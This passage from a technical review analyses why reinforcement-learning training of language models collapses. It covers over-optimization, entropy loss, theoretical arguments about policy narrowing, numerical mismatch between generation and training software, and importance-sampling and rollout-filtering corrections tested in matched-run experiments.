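Lin attributes the falls to over-optimization on a fixed task distribution. In this explanation, early training sharpens useful behaviour the model already had. Further training narrows the policy to brittle patterns that happened to earn reward, and overwrites the model's general ability to write code. Lin distinguishes this from catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses one skill while training on another.

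The 200-step run supports the distinction because its task never changed. The chains are weaker evidence because Lin describes their campaigns as covering different topics, from string manipulation to systems programming. A change of topic could affect what carries over from one campaign to the next, but it could not explain a fall in the middle of a campaign.

The evidence for over-optimization is thin. Lin tracked the pass rate during training but not the variety of the programs, so the narrowing is an inference. The term also fits poorly, because over-optimization usually means that a model exploits a flawed reward, which keeps rising while real performance falls. In Lin's runs, the reward itself fell. A very narrow policy can still earn reward on familiar problems, so something must also have made the updates harmful, such as steps that were too large or errors in the computed gradient.

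Training for a long time on a fixed set of problems does not always cause a sudden collapse. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on the same problems for 20 epochs (complete passes through the data). After the fifth epoch, success on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while accuracy on held-out problems stayed near 72%. On two harder benchmarks, single-attempt accuracy barely changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%. The policy did narrow, though, as its chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

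Lin's own retests are also evidence against a general loss of coding ability. After five campaigns of plain REINFORCE, the larger model scored 12.3% on one set of held-out Python problems and 41.5% on another. An untrained 32-billion-parameter model scored 34.2% on the second set. After ten campaigns, one seed scored only 0.9% on Python but 22.3% on C++, so its fault was serious but apparently narrow. A model that had started to write malformed Python answers could score this way.

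### Why the constraints failed

If the policy's score falls because the policy moves too far from the original model, penalizing that movement should help. Lin compared plain REINFORCE with two KL penalties over three campaigns of 50 steps. In every campaign, the highest score was at least 94%.

| Constraint | End of campaign 1 | End of campaign 2 | End of campaign 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 75% | 22% |
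| Fixed KL penalty (0.05) | 7% | 10% | 8% |
| KL penalty rising from 0.01 to 0.03 | 0% | 6% | 0% |

Lin calls the fixed penalty an elastic weight consolidation (EWC)-style constraint. EWC limits changes to the individual weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. The experiment used an ordinary KL penalty on the policy's outputs, so it didn't test EWC itself.

According to Lin, the penalty made the problem worse by tying each campaign to the degraded model left by the previous one. This cannot explain the first campaign, which had no degraded predecessor, and it does not fit the starting scores. When a campaign ended between 0% and 10%, the next one started from the same weights but initially scored between 56% and 75%. A model that had lost its ability could not score that high, so the low end scores probably reflect hard problems at least in part. The table shows that the penalties did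 not reliably produce high end scores, but it is weak evidence that they fail to prevent a real collapse.

### What the interventions achieved

Lin tried three methods to raise the final score. GRPO changes the update rule, and early stopping limits the length of each campaign. Between campaigns, CARE, a controller that Lin designed, compares the last score with the peak, then continues, shortens the next campaign or rejects the result. The table gives the final scores of the ten-campaign chains for the 7-billion-parameter model.

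| Update rule | Added control | Final score | 95% interval | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | none | 11.8% | 5.2 to 18.3 | 5 |
| REINFORCE | CARE | 13.8% | 2.8 to 27.3 | 5 |
| REINFORCE | early stopping | 22.2% | 14.1 to 28.0 | 3 |
| GRPO | none | 20.7% | 15.7 to 25.1 | 5 |
| GRPO | CARE | 20.4% | 10.9 to 28.6 | 5 |
| GRPO | early stopping | 17.0% | 0.0 to 28.1 | 3 |

The early-stopping rule sets each campaign's length from the previous one, rather than halting when the score falls. A campaign runs for three steps more than the previous one took to peak, with a minimum of 8 steps and a maximum of 20. It also starts from the best-scoring checkpoint rather than the last one. This nearly doubled the final score under REINFORCE and used about 55% of the computing time.

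GRPO did almost as well without any added control, but the gap between its peak and end scores was still 16.5 points, compared with 17.6 for REINFORCE. Its average peak was 2.6 points higher than REINFORCE's, and its average end score was 3.8 points higher. Progress also carried over better between campaigns. Under REINFORCE, the average end score fell from 17.8% in the first five campaigns to 15.6% in the last five, while under GRPO it rose from 19.0% to 21.8%.

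A likely reason is that GRPO, which subtracts the group's average score, makes no update when all 16 attempts succeed. REINFORCE gives each pass a raw score of 1 and still makes a full-sized update, so its weights drift more. However, subtracting the average does not stop a policy from narrowing, nor does it reduce the noise that makes the highest of many readings exceed the last one.

Combining GRPO with early stopping should help if GRPO improves what carries over and early stopping saves the peak. The combination beat GRPO alone by 2.7 and 3.7 points in two of three seeds. The third seed was at 33–34% after eight and nine campaigns, then peaked at 35% in the tenth and ended at zero, which pulled the average below that of GRPO alone. An engineer could have kept the checkpoint from the peak, but choosing the highest of several noisy scores is unreliable. In a shorter comparison on Python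 problems, a method that always carried the best-scoring checkpoint forward ended at 0.4%.

With so few seeds, the ranking of the methods is uncertain. On the larger model, CARE led plain REINFORCE by 14.1 points after three seeds, but by only about two after five. On the smaller model, CARE reached 9.5%, GRPO 6.8% and REINFORCE 4.9%. The interval for the difference between CARE and REINFORCE on matched seeds, 0.4 to 8.9 points, just excludes zero. The 7-billion-parameter model had scored 25% on Lin's held-out Python problems before training, so even the best average in the table may not be an improvement over the untrained model.

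Lin also ran one 20-step campaign on Google's Gemma model. Its score rose from 0% to 32.8% and then fell back to 0%, so the pattern may not be specific to Qwen.

### Entropy spent to buy reward

A well-known account of narrowing predicts a plateau rather than a fall. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models on maths and single-answer coding and found that one formula fitted the relation between entropy H and held-out accuracy R:

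R = −a · exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. As training lowers the entropy, accuracy rises toward a ceiling of b − a, which it reaches at zero entropy. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, for example, accuracy is 16% at an entropy of 1, 37% at 0.5 and 48% at 0.1, and the ceiling is 50%. The first 200 of 2,400 training steps accounted for 73% of the models' entropy loss and 76% of their gains.

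Entropy falls because the tokens with high advantages in these runs tend to be ones that were already likely, and making them more likely concentrates the policy further. Updates that raise the probability of rare tokens with high advantages spread the policy out, but not enough to offset this. Cui and colleagues slow the fall in entropy with two methods that act only on the tokens that contribute most to it. Clip-Cov leaves a few of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them.

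Under the formula, accuracy cannot fall while entropy is falling. In the example above, accuracy would return to zero only if entropy rose to 1.25, which is higher than where the run began. Entropy rose in some of the game runs that collapsed, but Cui and colleagues fitted their curve to runs that improved and levelled off, so it may not hold for a policy that is breaking down. They also caution that the relation is not universal, since other models and training data have shown different patterns.

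*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models that lose more entropy are more poorly calibrated, so their confidence is a worse guide to whether they are right. Low entropy can explain why a run stops improving and why the model seldom tries alternatives, but a sudden fall needs a further cause.

### A proof that narrowing must end in a fall

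Huang, Xu and Li (2026) argue in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that no further cause is needed. They trained models on maths, science and coding questions, again with single answers. Several runs improved and then dropped abruptly under GRPO, two of its variants, and GRPO with penalties for moving away from the reference model.

Their theory groups solutions into strategies according to how they respond to training. If U is the direction in weight space that makes a solution more probable, an update on solution j changes the log-probability of solution i by approximately

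learning rate × advantage of j × (Uᵢ · Uⱼ)

Two solutions belong to the same strategy if an update that favours one also favours the other, and if both respond similarly to updates on other solutions. In tests on maths problems, these strategies largely matched methods that a person would recognise as different.

The first theorem states that if accuracy stays above zero, training will very probably put almost all of the probability for a question on one strategy. The second sets a minimum for the number of usable strategies across a test set of N questions:

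number of strategies ≥ c · m · N^(P − γ)

P is the accuracy, m is the smallest number of strategies the model had for any question at the start, γ is the chance that an answer to one question is the correct answer to another, and c is a constant. Huang and colleagues argue that training shrinks the number of strategies until it falls below this minimum, and accuracy then has to collapse.

The minimum is too low to force that result. Suppose a test set has 500 questions, the model began with four equally likely strategies for each, and γ is negligible. An accuracy of 70% then requires about 100 strategies in total. A model with one strategy per question has 500, so it can be as narrow as the first theorem predicts and still meet the requirement.

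They also make the argument using entropy, saying that concentrating on one strategy removes more entropy than training can remove in the period the theorem covers. This depends on an estimate that the policy barely moves during that period. With their learning rate of one millionth and solutions of 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, the probability of a solution changes by roughly 0.1% to 1%. But a policy that has moved so little cannot have concentrated on one strategy, and its accuracy cannot have collapsed either. The contradiction therefore suggests that the two approximations cannot both hold, but it does not show that accuracy must collapse.

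The theory also allows exceptions, which makes it harder to test. Because the first theorem is only probabilistic, Huang and colleagues expect some runs not to collapse. On a science benchmark with four answer choices, different questions often share an answer, so the second theorem does not apply and concentration need not cause performance to fall.

A third theorem is more persuasive and relevant to Lin's failed constraints. It shows that a fixed KL penalty cannot always keep a policy using several strategies. Under the usual KL penalty, the best policy gives each strategy a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(reward / β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If two strategies start out equally likely, one earns 0.2 more reward and β is 0.05, the better one gets 98% of the probability. This explains why a KL penalty may not prevent narrowing, although the policy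 in this example narrows to the strategy that earns more.

The experiments do more than the proof to support the idea that variety protects a run. In the method tested, Mesh Learning, another language model suggests four approaches to each training problem, and an added term in the objective stops any one approach from growing much faster than the others. Accuracy stayed stable in these runs while the comparison runs collapsed. On the AIME 2026 maths competition, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 56.7% with Mesh Learning, against 43.3% with the best alternative. The suggestions alone made little difference, so the balancing term seems to be responsible. That term may also slow the policy's movement in general, and a run that balanced arbitrary groups of solutions would help separate this effect from the effect of variety.

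Huang and colleagues also propose a warning signal, the Mirrored Entanglement Index, which measures how much a group's solutions pull the model's outputs in the same direction. The index is about 1 when the solutions are unrelated and equals the group size, here 16, when they are identical. In a GRPO run, it crossed the alarm threshold of 1.013 early in training, well before its final surge and the fall in accuracy. An engineer would know from the alarm that the policy had begun to narrow, but not when it would fail.

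In one of their examples, a collapsed model was asked for the eighth term of a geometric sequence. It still chose a valid method and correctly reached 273375/703125, which simplifies to 243/625, but in the last step it gave the answer as 9/25.

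## Tool-using maths agents: when generation and training software disagree

The explanations so far concern what a policy learns from its rewards. After four training runs failed in the same way and the standard fixes did not help, engineers at ByteDance looked instead at the software that runs the model.

### Four failed runs

*When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes runs that used GRPO to train Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model, on maths problems. The model worked on each problem over several turns, calling tools and reading the results. At each training step it made 16 attempts at each of 64 problems, or 1,024 rollouts, and the learning rate was one millionth.

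Some runs were on-policy, with all 1,024 rollouts going into a single update to the weights that produced them. In others, which were off-policy, the training software split the rollouts into four batches of 256 and made one update per batch, so the last three updates used rollouts from slightly older weights.

All four runs learned steadily until the gradient norm exploded and the model collapsed. The on-policy runs failed too, so older weights could not fully explain the collapse, and the team began to suspect the training system. Liu and colleagues have since revised their account, correcting several derivations and figure readings and limiting each claim to the runs that support it.

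### One set of weights, two sets of probabilities

Most training systems run the model in two programs. An inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, generates the rollouts, and a training framework, such as FSDP or Megatron-LM, computes the gradients. Engineers optimise the engine for speed and the framework for numerical accuracy. The two programs give slightly different probabilities for the same text, even with the same weights.

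The difference comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01. A language model performs a vast number of additions for every token, and the two programs group them differently.

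*Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) identifies three differences between the generation engine and the training framework. Their attention routines add terms in different orders. The engine often stores its cached data about the text as 8-bit numbers, while the framework uses higher precision. The two programs also combine operations differently into kernels, the small routines that run on the GPU, so they round intermediate results at different points.

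In mixture-of-experts models, rounding differences can also change which weights a token passes through. For each token, a router ranks many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only the top few. If two experts are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one the router picks. *LLM-RL Training Stability* (Lu, 2025), a review, puts the typical gap between the programs at about 0.002 for ordinary models and 0.008 for mixture-of-experts models. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) reports that the gap grows with the size of a mixture-of-experts model if the engine uses 8-bit numbers and the framework uses 16-bit ones. Using 8-bit numbers in both removed the part of the gap caused by the difference in precision.

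Expert routing cannot explain the ByteDance failures, because Qwen3-14B is a dense model, with no experts. Yao, Liu and colleagues also found the disagreement between generation and training software in a dense 32-billion-parameter model, and training went better once they corrected for it.

### How the disagreement biases the update

Let π_train(y) and π_gen(y) be the probabilities that the training and generation programs assign to a complete rollout y, and let R(y) be its reward. The correct update averages over rollouts from the training program's distribution:

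g = Σ π_train(y) · R(y) · ∇ log π_train(y)

The rollouts actually come from the generation program, so the system computes

g′ = Σ π_gen(y) · R(y) · ∇ log π_train(y)

Subtracting one from the other gives the bias:

g′ − g = Σ π_train(y) · [ π_gen(y) / π_train(y) − 1 ] · R(y) · ∇ log π_train(y)

The bias is zero if the programs agree on every rollout. Otherwise, each rollout adds an error that depends on how far the ratio in brackets is from 1. Collecting more rollouts does not reduce the bias, because the error is in the average itself.

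Suppose the model produces a certain kind of garbled rollout with probability 1 in 100 under the generation engine and 1 in 10,000 under the training framework. A batch of 1,024 rollouts from the engine will contain about ten of them, whereas sampling from the framework's distribution would produce about one every ten batches. The update then depends partly on text to which the framework assigns very low probability.

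Clipping does not catch this mismatch. *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (Li, 2025), from the documentation of a widely used training library, describes a common mistake in which the software calculates the importance ratio entirely from the training framework's probabilities before and after the update, ignoring those of the engine that generated the text. In an on-policy run, this ratio is exactly 1 for every token, so clipping never acts.

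A rollout's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so small differences per token can become large over a whole rollout. If the generation engine computes a probability 0.1% higher than the training framework does for every token, its probability for the rollout is about 2.7 times the framework's after 1,000 tokens (1.001¹⁰⁰⁰) and about 22,000 times after 10,000.

Sampling favours errors in one direction, because the engine is more likely to choose a token whose probability it has overestimated. Li, Xu and colleagues prove that this biases the errors for rare tokens. Averaged over all sampled tokens, the logarithm of π_gen / π_train is the KL divergence between the two programs, which is never negative. If the errors were random and went equally in both directions, most would cancel, and errors of 0.1% would typically change the ratio of a 10,000-token rollout by only about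 10%.

### What changing the GPU did

The size of the disagreement depends on the hardware, because different GPUs use different kernels. Lu gives ranges for the KL divergence per token on three Nvidia GPUs. The last column of the table shows each figure multiplied by 1,000 tokens and converted to a ratio.

| GPU | Disagreement per token | Typical π_gen / π_train after 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
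| H20 | 0.0005 to 0.001 | 1.6 to 2.7 |
| L20 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 2.7 to 22,000 |
| A100 | 0.01 to 1 | 22,000 or more |

The four ByteDance runs used L20 GPUs. According to Lu, a run that collapsed on L20s could become stable immediately when engineers resumed it from a checkpoint on H20s with the same code. If so, the weights in that checkpoint were still good enough to train, and later updates caused the damage.

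This is better evidence than a correlation between two curves, but it needs a control run that restarts the same checkpoint on L20s, because a second attempt can avoid a collapse by chance, as the repeated Gemma 4 run showed.

The ranking of the GPUs also reflects software more than the chips themselves. Lu notes that turning off one optional routine, cascade attention, greatly reduces the disagreement on A100s.

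Lu recommends tracking the KL divergence between the generation and training programs during training, because a spike in it often precedes a collapse. The spike could be a cause of the collapse or an early symptom, since a policy that has started writing improbable text will make the programs disagree more. The logs in *LEGO-RL* did not show which it was. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that the disagreement depends on the weights reached during training and that smaller updates suppress it, so it is not a fixed property of the hardware.

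### Why improbable tokens matter

Li, Xu and colleagues model the disagreement as a small error in the score the network gives to each possible token before it converts the scores to probabilities. If no error exceeds ε, the error in the log-probability of a token with probability p is at most approximately

2ε · (1 − p)

With ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.02% for a token with a probability of 0.99, 1% at 0.5, and almost 2% at 0.001, so it is much tighter for near-certain tokens than for rare ones.

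However, the formula caps the error for rare tokens. Lu describes cases where the framework's probability is orders of magnitude below the engine's. A hundredfold gap requires ε to be at least 2.3, far more than ordinary rounding error. Either the programs sometimes differ by more than rounding, or something else contributes to the largest gaps.

Rare tokens also produce larger gradients, even when the programs agree. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleTIR*, show that the gradient for a sampled token c, measured at the network's output scores, is proportional to

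importance ratio × |advantage| × √( 1 − 2P(c) + Σ P(j)² )

P(c) is the probability of the sampled token, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. If the model samples a token with probability 0.99, the square root is about 0.014. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.99 but samples a very unlikely one, the square root is about 1.4, a hundred times larger.

The square root cannot exceed √2, so it can keep gradients high but cannot make them explode. Xue and colleagues attribute the explosions to the importance ratio. If a token's probability rises from one in a million to one in 100,000 between updates, its ratio is 10, and clipping does not limit that ratio when the rollout failed. This explanation fits their runs, which made four updates per batch of rollouts, but not ByteDance's on-policy runs if their ratios were fixed at 1. In that case, the growth must have come from many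 improbable tokens in one batch, or from amplification deeper in the network, which the formula does not cover.

### What tool output adds

The model does not write a tool's output, such as an error message or a long list of numbers, and often assigns it a low probability. The training software leaves this text out of the loss, so the model does not learn to imitate it, but the model's next turn still depends on it. When the context is unfamiliar, the model spreads probability over more tokens and samples rare ones more often. These rare tokens then become part of the context for later turns.

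Xue and colleagues tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to solve maths problems with a Python interpreter. Training was smooth when the model wrote a single response, with optional code, but when it could continue for up to five turns, the gradient norm spiked repeatedly and performance collapsed. They examined one multi-turn rollout token by token. The model's own text had high probabilities in the first turn, but low-probability stretches appeared in the second and third turns, and the fourth was nonsense.

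Their remedy removes a whole rollout from the update if it contains a void turn, in which the model produces neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. The table gives each method's highest scores, in percent, on two sets of maths problems within 1,000 gradient steps.

| Method | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 20.8 | 73.1 |
| Ignore the least probable tokens | 23.3 | 72.8 |
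| Ignore tokens with the highest importance ratios | 26.3 | 75.0 |
| End the attempt at a void turn but still train on it | 26.1 | 77.3 |
| Remove rollouts with a void turn | 50.5 | 88.4 |

Without the filter, the agent did slightly worse on AIME than a model trained without tools, which scored 22.1%.

Removing improbable tokens barely helped, though it should have worked if they were the direct cause of the instability. Xue and colleagues reply that the thresholds are hard to tune and that ignoring a few tokens doesn't solve the problem of credit assignment. When an agent reasons well for two turns and then breaks down, GRPO penalises all of its turns equally, so the policy learns to avoid long interactions. Ending the attempt at a void turn removes the nonsense that would have followed, but the good early turns are still penalised. That variant performed poorly, which suggests that the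 penalty matters a great deal.

*SimpleTIR* supports the link from tool output to improbable tokens and unstable training. It did not measure how far the generation and training software disagreed, so it does not support the claim that numerical disagreement is how improbable tokens destabilise training. It is also not independent of the ByteDance work, because Yingru Li is an author of both.

Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a small reproduction of a problem seen in larger systems. The company tracked the 95th percentile of how far each token's probability had moved from that of a reference policy, separately for text written before and after a tool call. This measure grew steadily after tool calls, while in other text it held steady or fell. The overall loss, reward and entropy showed no sign of trouble during the same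 period.

When Microsoft restricted what the tools could return, the growth largely stopped. This suggests that the content of the tool output matters, not just the number of turns. But the experiments were short, and the ratios compare the policy with its reference. They show that the policy moves furthest in these contexts, not that the generation and training software disagree about them.

Agent software can also cause mismatches unrelated to rounding. *Token-In, Token-Out Done Right* describes training code that converts the model's tokens to text to find a tool call, then converts the text back to tokens for the next turn. The new tokens can differ from the originals, in which case the gradient applies to a sequence the model never sampled. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *RTPO* that many agents generate each turn from a shortened or summarised history, while the training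 software calculates probabilities from the full one. The resulting error tends to grow in later turns as the agent omits more text.

### Correcting the ratio

Importance sampling is the textbook remedy for training on data from the wrong distribution. The software multiplies each rollout's contribution by π_train(y) / π_gen(y), so rollouts that the engine produces too often count for less. Li and Liu (2025) show in one line that this removes the bias:

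Σ π_gen(y) · [ π_train(y) / π_gen(y) ] · f(y) = Σ π_train(y) · f(y) = g

Here f(y) is R(y) · ∇ log π_train(y). The weighting makes the update noisy because each weight is a product of thousands of token ratios, so most rollouts may contribute almost nothing while a few dominate. At the upper end of the L20 range, a typical 1,000-token rollout would receive a weight of 1/22,000.

Truncated importance sampling limits the damage by capping large weights, often at a value between 2 and 10. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that this stabilises training even when the engine uses very low precision. Masked importance sampling discards any rollout whose weight exceeds the cap. Li recommends truncation if the extreme rollouts still contain useful information and masking if they are probably garbage. Masking worked better in the experiments Lu summarises, and the runs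 went on to exceed their best score from before the collapse.

Both methods can also work token by token, which is much less noisy but only partly corrects the bias. Suppose the engine gives one token a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the framework gives it 1 in 100,000, while both give the same probabilities for the other 99 tokens of the rollout. Token-level correction gives that token a weight of 0.01 and leaves the rest at 1, even though the engine produced the later tokens only because it had sampled the improbable one. Sequence-level correction gives the whole rollout a weight of 0.01.

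Li and Liu show that the bias of the token-level method can grow with the square of the rollout's length. For a 10,000-token rollout, that is a factor of 100 million, so the guarantee is useless unless the generation and training programs agree almost perfectly.

Sequence-level weights, however, put long rollouts at a disadvantage. If the average token ratio is 1.1, a 10-token answer has a weight of 2.6 and a 100-token answer has one of about 13,800. A fixed cap between these values would reject only the long answer, even though both have the same average token ratio. For agents, this would train the policy to stop early. Li instead filters on the geometric mean of the token ratios, which does not depend on length, and keeps only rollouts for which it is between 0.999 and 1.001.

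A check based on the average disagreement across a rollout can miss a single bad token. If the two programs' probabilities differ a hundredfold on one token of a 10,000-token rollout and agree on the rest, the geometric mean of the ratios differs from 1 by less than 0.0005, so the rollout passes. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that the guarantees for long rollouts depend on the largest disagreement at any token, so its method discards the whole rollout when that disagreement exceeds a limit.

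*LongCat-Next* (2026) uses a similar rule for a model that processes text, images and audio. While the team trained it to answer questions about images, which is not an agent task, entropy and the disagreement between the programs rose together. The model began to produce garbled tokens, and training on them made them more likely. The team added two filters:

- The entropy filter discards a rollout whose entropy is a set number of standard deviations above the batch average.
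- The difference filter discards a rollout if the two programs' probabilities for any single token differ by more than a fixed amount.

Rewards then rose steadily. The difference filter, though, uses the difference between the two programs' probabilities for a token, not their ratio. If one program gives a token a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the other gives it 1 in 100,000, the difference is less than 0.001, so any practical threshold would let the token through. The filter mainly catches tokens to which one program gives a high probability and the other a low one. The entropy filter, rather than the difference filter, probably removes garbled text made of rare tokens.

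IcePop, another method in Lu's review, uses the ratio for individual tokens, ignoring any token whose probability in the framework is less than half or more than five times its probability in the engine. Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning prevents the problem earlier by excluding tokens less than about two millionths as probable as the top choice. The model can then neither sample them nor train on them, but this slightly biases what it learns.

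Discarding rollouts may only delay a collapse, as with the filters in the game experiments. *Beyond Precision* warns that runs with masking or clipping can still collapse if they continue long enough. Engineers can also make the generation and training software agree exactly, but according to Lu this makes training roughly 2.4 times slower.

### Stale rollouts

Rollouts from older weights cause the same kind of bias. If π_old is the framework's probability under the weights that generated a rollout and π_now its probability under the current weights, then

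π_now / π_gen = ( π_old / π_gen ) × ( π_now / π_old )

The first factor comes from the software disagreement and the second from staleness. The two factors multiply, so a system may tolerate either alone but fail when both are present.

Agents are especially prone to staleness because their attempts vary widely in length. To keep GPUs busy, many systems train asynchronously, updating the weights while slow attempts are still running. Shorter attempts may have changed the policy several times before a long one finishes. *RTPO* points out that clipping each token separately does not correct the probability of the whole attempt, so the longest attempts get the least accurate updates.

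Zheng, Zhao and Chen ask in the subtitle of *Prosperity before Collapse* (2025) how far reinforcement learning can go with stale data. Later experiments suggest that the answer depends on the algorithm and on which tokens it learns from. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model was trained for 1,600 updates, with 4, 8 or 16 updates per batch of rollouts. Average accuracy was lower at 16 than at 4 for every algorithm, a decline rather than a collapse, though at least 80% of tokens remained effectively on-policy. In *BAPO* (2025), greater staleness made GRPO less stable and its entropy fall faster.

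*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces collapse to a narrow group of tokens. With very stale rollouts, the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 removed too much useful information. Widening it to between 0 and 5 restored fast early learning but allowed the run to collapse later. Tokens in below-average rollouts triggered the collapse when the current policy assigned them a much lower probability than the old policy had. The harmful updates came from the text after those tokens.

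Normal clipping blocks this kind of update, because it stops lowering the probability of a token in a failed rollout once the token's ratio is below 0.8. Software disagreement can let the update through, because the framework's own ratio does not reflect that the engine gave the token a higher probability than the framework did. DeepSeek-V3.2's remedy, as Lu describes it, targets nearly the same cases by discarding a rollout only if its advantage is negative and the policy has moved too far from the one that generated it.

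Staleness can also make the timing of collapse consistent across runs. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026), runs with different random seeds had nearly identical curves and all collapsed in the same rollout batch. This would be hard to explain if each collapse depended on an unlucky rollout.

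## Control experiments: is the software disagreement a cause or a symptom?

A spike in the disagreement between the generation engine and the training framework could cause a collapse or be an early symptom of one. To tell which, researchers have to remove the disagreement, keep everything else the same and see whether the run still collapses.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), a ByteDance study, removes the software disagreement by using VeXact, a generation engine whose token probabilities match those of the training framework bit for bit. Its experiments use single-answer maths problems, so they test the numerical explanation without tools or multiple turns.

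### Removing the disagreement

VeXact runs the same model code as the training framework and uses batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order however many requests share a batch. Ordinary kernels change the order with the batch size, so even a single engine can give the same text slightly different probabilities at different times.

The simplest comparison uses REINFORCE with one update per batch of rollouts, because clipping could hide or distort the effect. The team trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on responses of up to 20,480 tokens. With the standard vLLM engine, the model improved at first but degraded after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its reward on the AIME 2024 maths competition fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the same recipe kept improving, reaching a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME reward of 0.534. A dense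 1.7-billion-parameter model was also much more stable with VeXact.

Two runs can differ by chance, but the matched version was more stable each time the team repeated the comparison under GRPO, with three random seeds, a second dataset and a small Llama model. The matched runs still had ordinary sampling noise and trained on their own outputs. In these experiments, then, the disagreement was a necessary part of the failure, not just a symptom.

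### Two sources for the old probability, and two failures

GRPO's clipping compares a token's current probability with its old one, and there are two common ways to obtain the old one. In recomputation, the training framework calculates it after the engine has generated the text. In bypass, the framework uses the probability the engine recorded while sampling. The team tested both on Qwen3-1.7B, with four updates per batch of rollouts.

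| Setup | Ratio used for clipping | Training reward |
|---|---|---|
| VeXact | the two versions are identical | stays around 0.93 |
| vLLM, recomputation | framework now / framework before | falls from 0.87 to 0.40 by step 650, partly recovers, falls again after step 1,610 and is near zero after step 1,665 |
| vLLM, bypass | framework now / engine before | falls to about 0.4 and does not reach zero |

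The last fall under recomputation took only about 55 steps, which makes it the closest of these to a cliff.

Suppose the engine gives a token a probability of 0.010 and the framework gives it 0.002. The engine then samples the token five times as often as the framework would. Under recomputation, the ratio starts at 0.002/0.002 = 1, so nothing corrects for the excess.

Under bypass, the ratio starts at 0.002/0.010 = 0.2. That is the right weight if the rollout succeeded. If it failed, clipping removes the token from the update because the ratio is below 0.8, just as it would if the policy had already moved that far, so the policy does not learn to avoid the token. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, make the general point that a ratio combining software disagreement with policy movement can restrict an update before the policy has moved.

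The VeXact paper gives another reason why bypass fails. The optimiser improves the policy as the framework computes it, but the next rollouts come from the policy as the engine computes it. An update's apparent improvement can depend on rounding in the framework that doesn't occur in the engine, in which case it never reaches the rollouts.

To check this, the team recalculated the probabilities of earlier rollouts after each update. Tokens from above-average rollouts should have become more likely and those from below-average rollouts less likely. Over the first ten steps of a run on grade-school maths, 17.3% of tokens changed probability in the wrong direction with vLLM, and none did with VeXact.

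If the updates had no effect on the engine's policy, about half of the tokens would move the wrong way, so at 17.3% most of the learning still reaches the engine. The figure also counts tokens equally however far they moved, and rounding can easily reverse a tiny change. The zero for VeXact probably leaves some tokens out, because successful and failed attempts at a problem often begin with the same word, whose probability cannot rise for one and fall for the other. The test shows that the disagreement interferes with updates from the start, but not how this interference builds up to a collapse hundreds of steps later.

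### Why the KL curve stayed flat

Under recomputation, the KL estimates stayed almost flat for the first 700 steps, while the training reward fell by more than half. The team calculated them from the clipping ratio r, using two standard formulas:

K₁ = −log r  K₃ = (r − 1) − log r

Under recomputation, r compares the framework with itself, so neither formula uses the engine's probabilities. K₁ is also weak because positive and negative values cancel in the average. Under bypass, where r includes the engine's probabilities, both estimates rose noticeably.

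The flat curve measures a different quantity from the KL divergence between the generation and training programs, so it does not contradict Lu's advice to monitor that divergence. Many training dashboards have a line labelled KL, and an engineer needs to know which two distributions it compares.

The team found an earlier sign, which appeared while the KL estimates still looked normal. They separated tokens from above-average and below-average rollouts and measured how much each group's changing ratios contributed to the loss. Under recomputation, the two groups' contributions drifted apart, with a larger shift for tokens from below-average rollouts. The contributions stayed near zero when measured against the engine's probabilities.

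An average can also hide large gaps on a few tokens. In the GRPO runs, the average gap was small, but the largest gap in log-probability was close to 1, a factor of about 2.7 in probability. *LongCat-Next* reports more extreme cases, in which the engine gave a token a probability above 0.4 and the framework gave it as little as 0.01. The other tokens in the same sequence differed by only about 0.001 on average, but one or a few extreme tokens were often enough to make the sequence break down.

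### Which corrections came close

The team used a matched run as a reference to judge how much of the lost performance each correction recovered. It tested some corrections that reject whole rollouts and others that also cap the importance weights of individual tokens.

Rejecting rollouts worked better when the rule used only the ratio between the two programs' probabilities at the time of sampling. Including later policy changes in the ratio gave lower rewards, probably because clipping already limits those changes. The best versions combined this rejection rule with a cap of 2 on token weights and closely followed the VeXact curve. The cap limits the effect of isolated bad tokens, while rejection removes rollouts in which many small differences add up.

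This also supports the causal account, since correcting the sampling error had nearly the same effect as removing it. But the comparison used one small model, and the best thresholds may differ in other settings.

### Other matched runs

An earlier experiment gave the same result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, compared three maths runs starting from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The uncorrected run collapsed, with the loss and the KL divergence between the two programs both spiking around step 318. The other two runs trained smoothly. One used importance weighting and had a divergence of around 0.001, while the other was bitwise-matched and had a divergence of exactly zero. Training can therefore stay stable despite a small disagreement if the update accounts for it.

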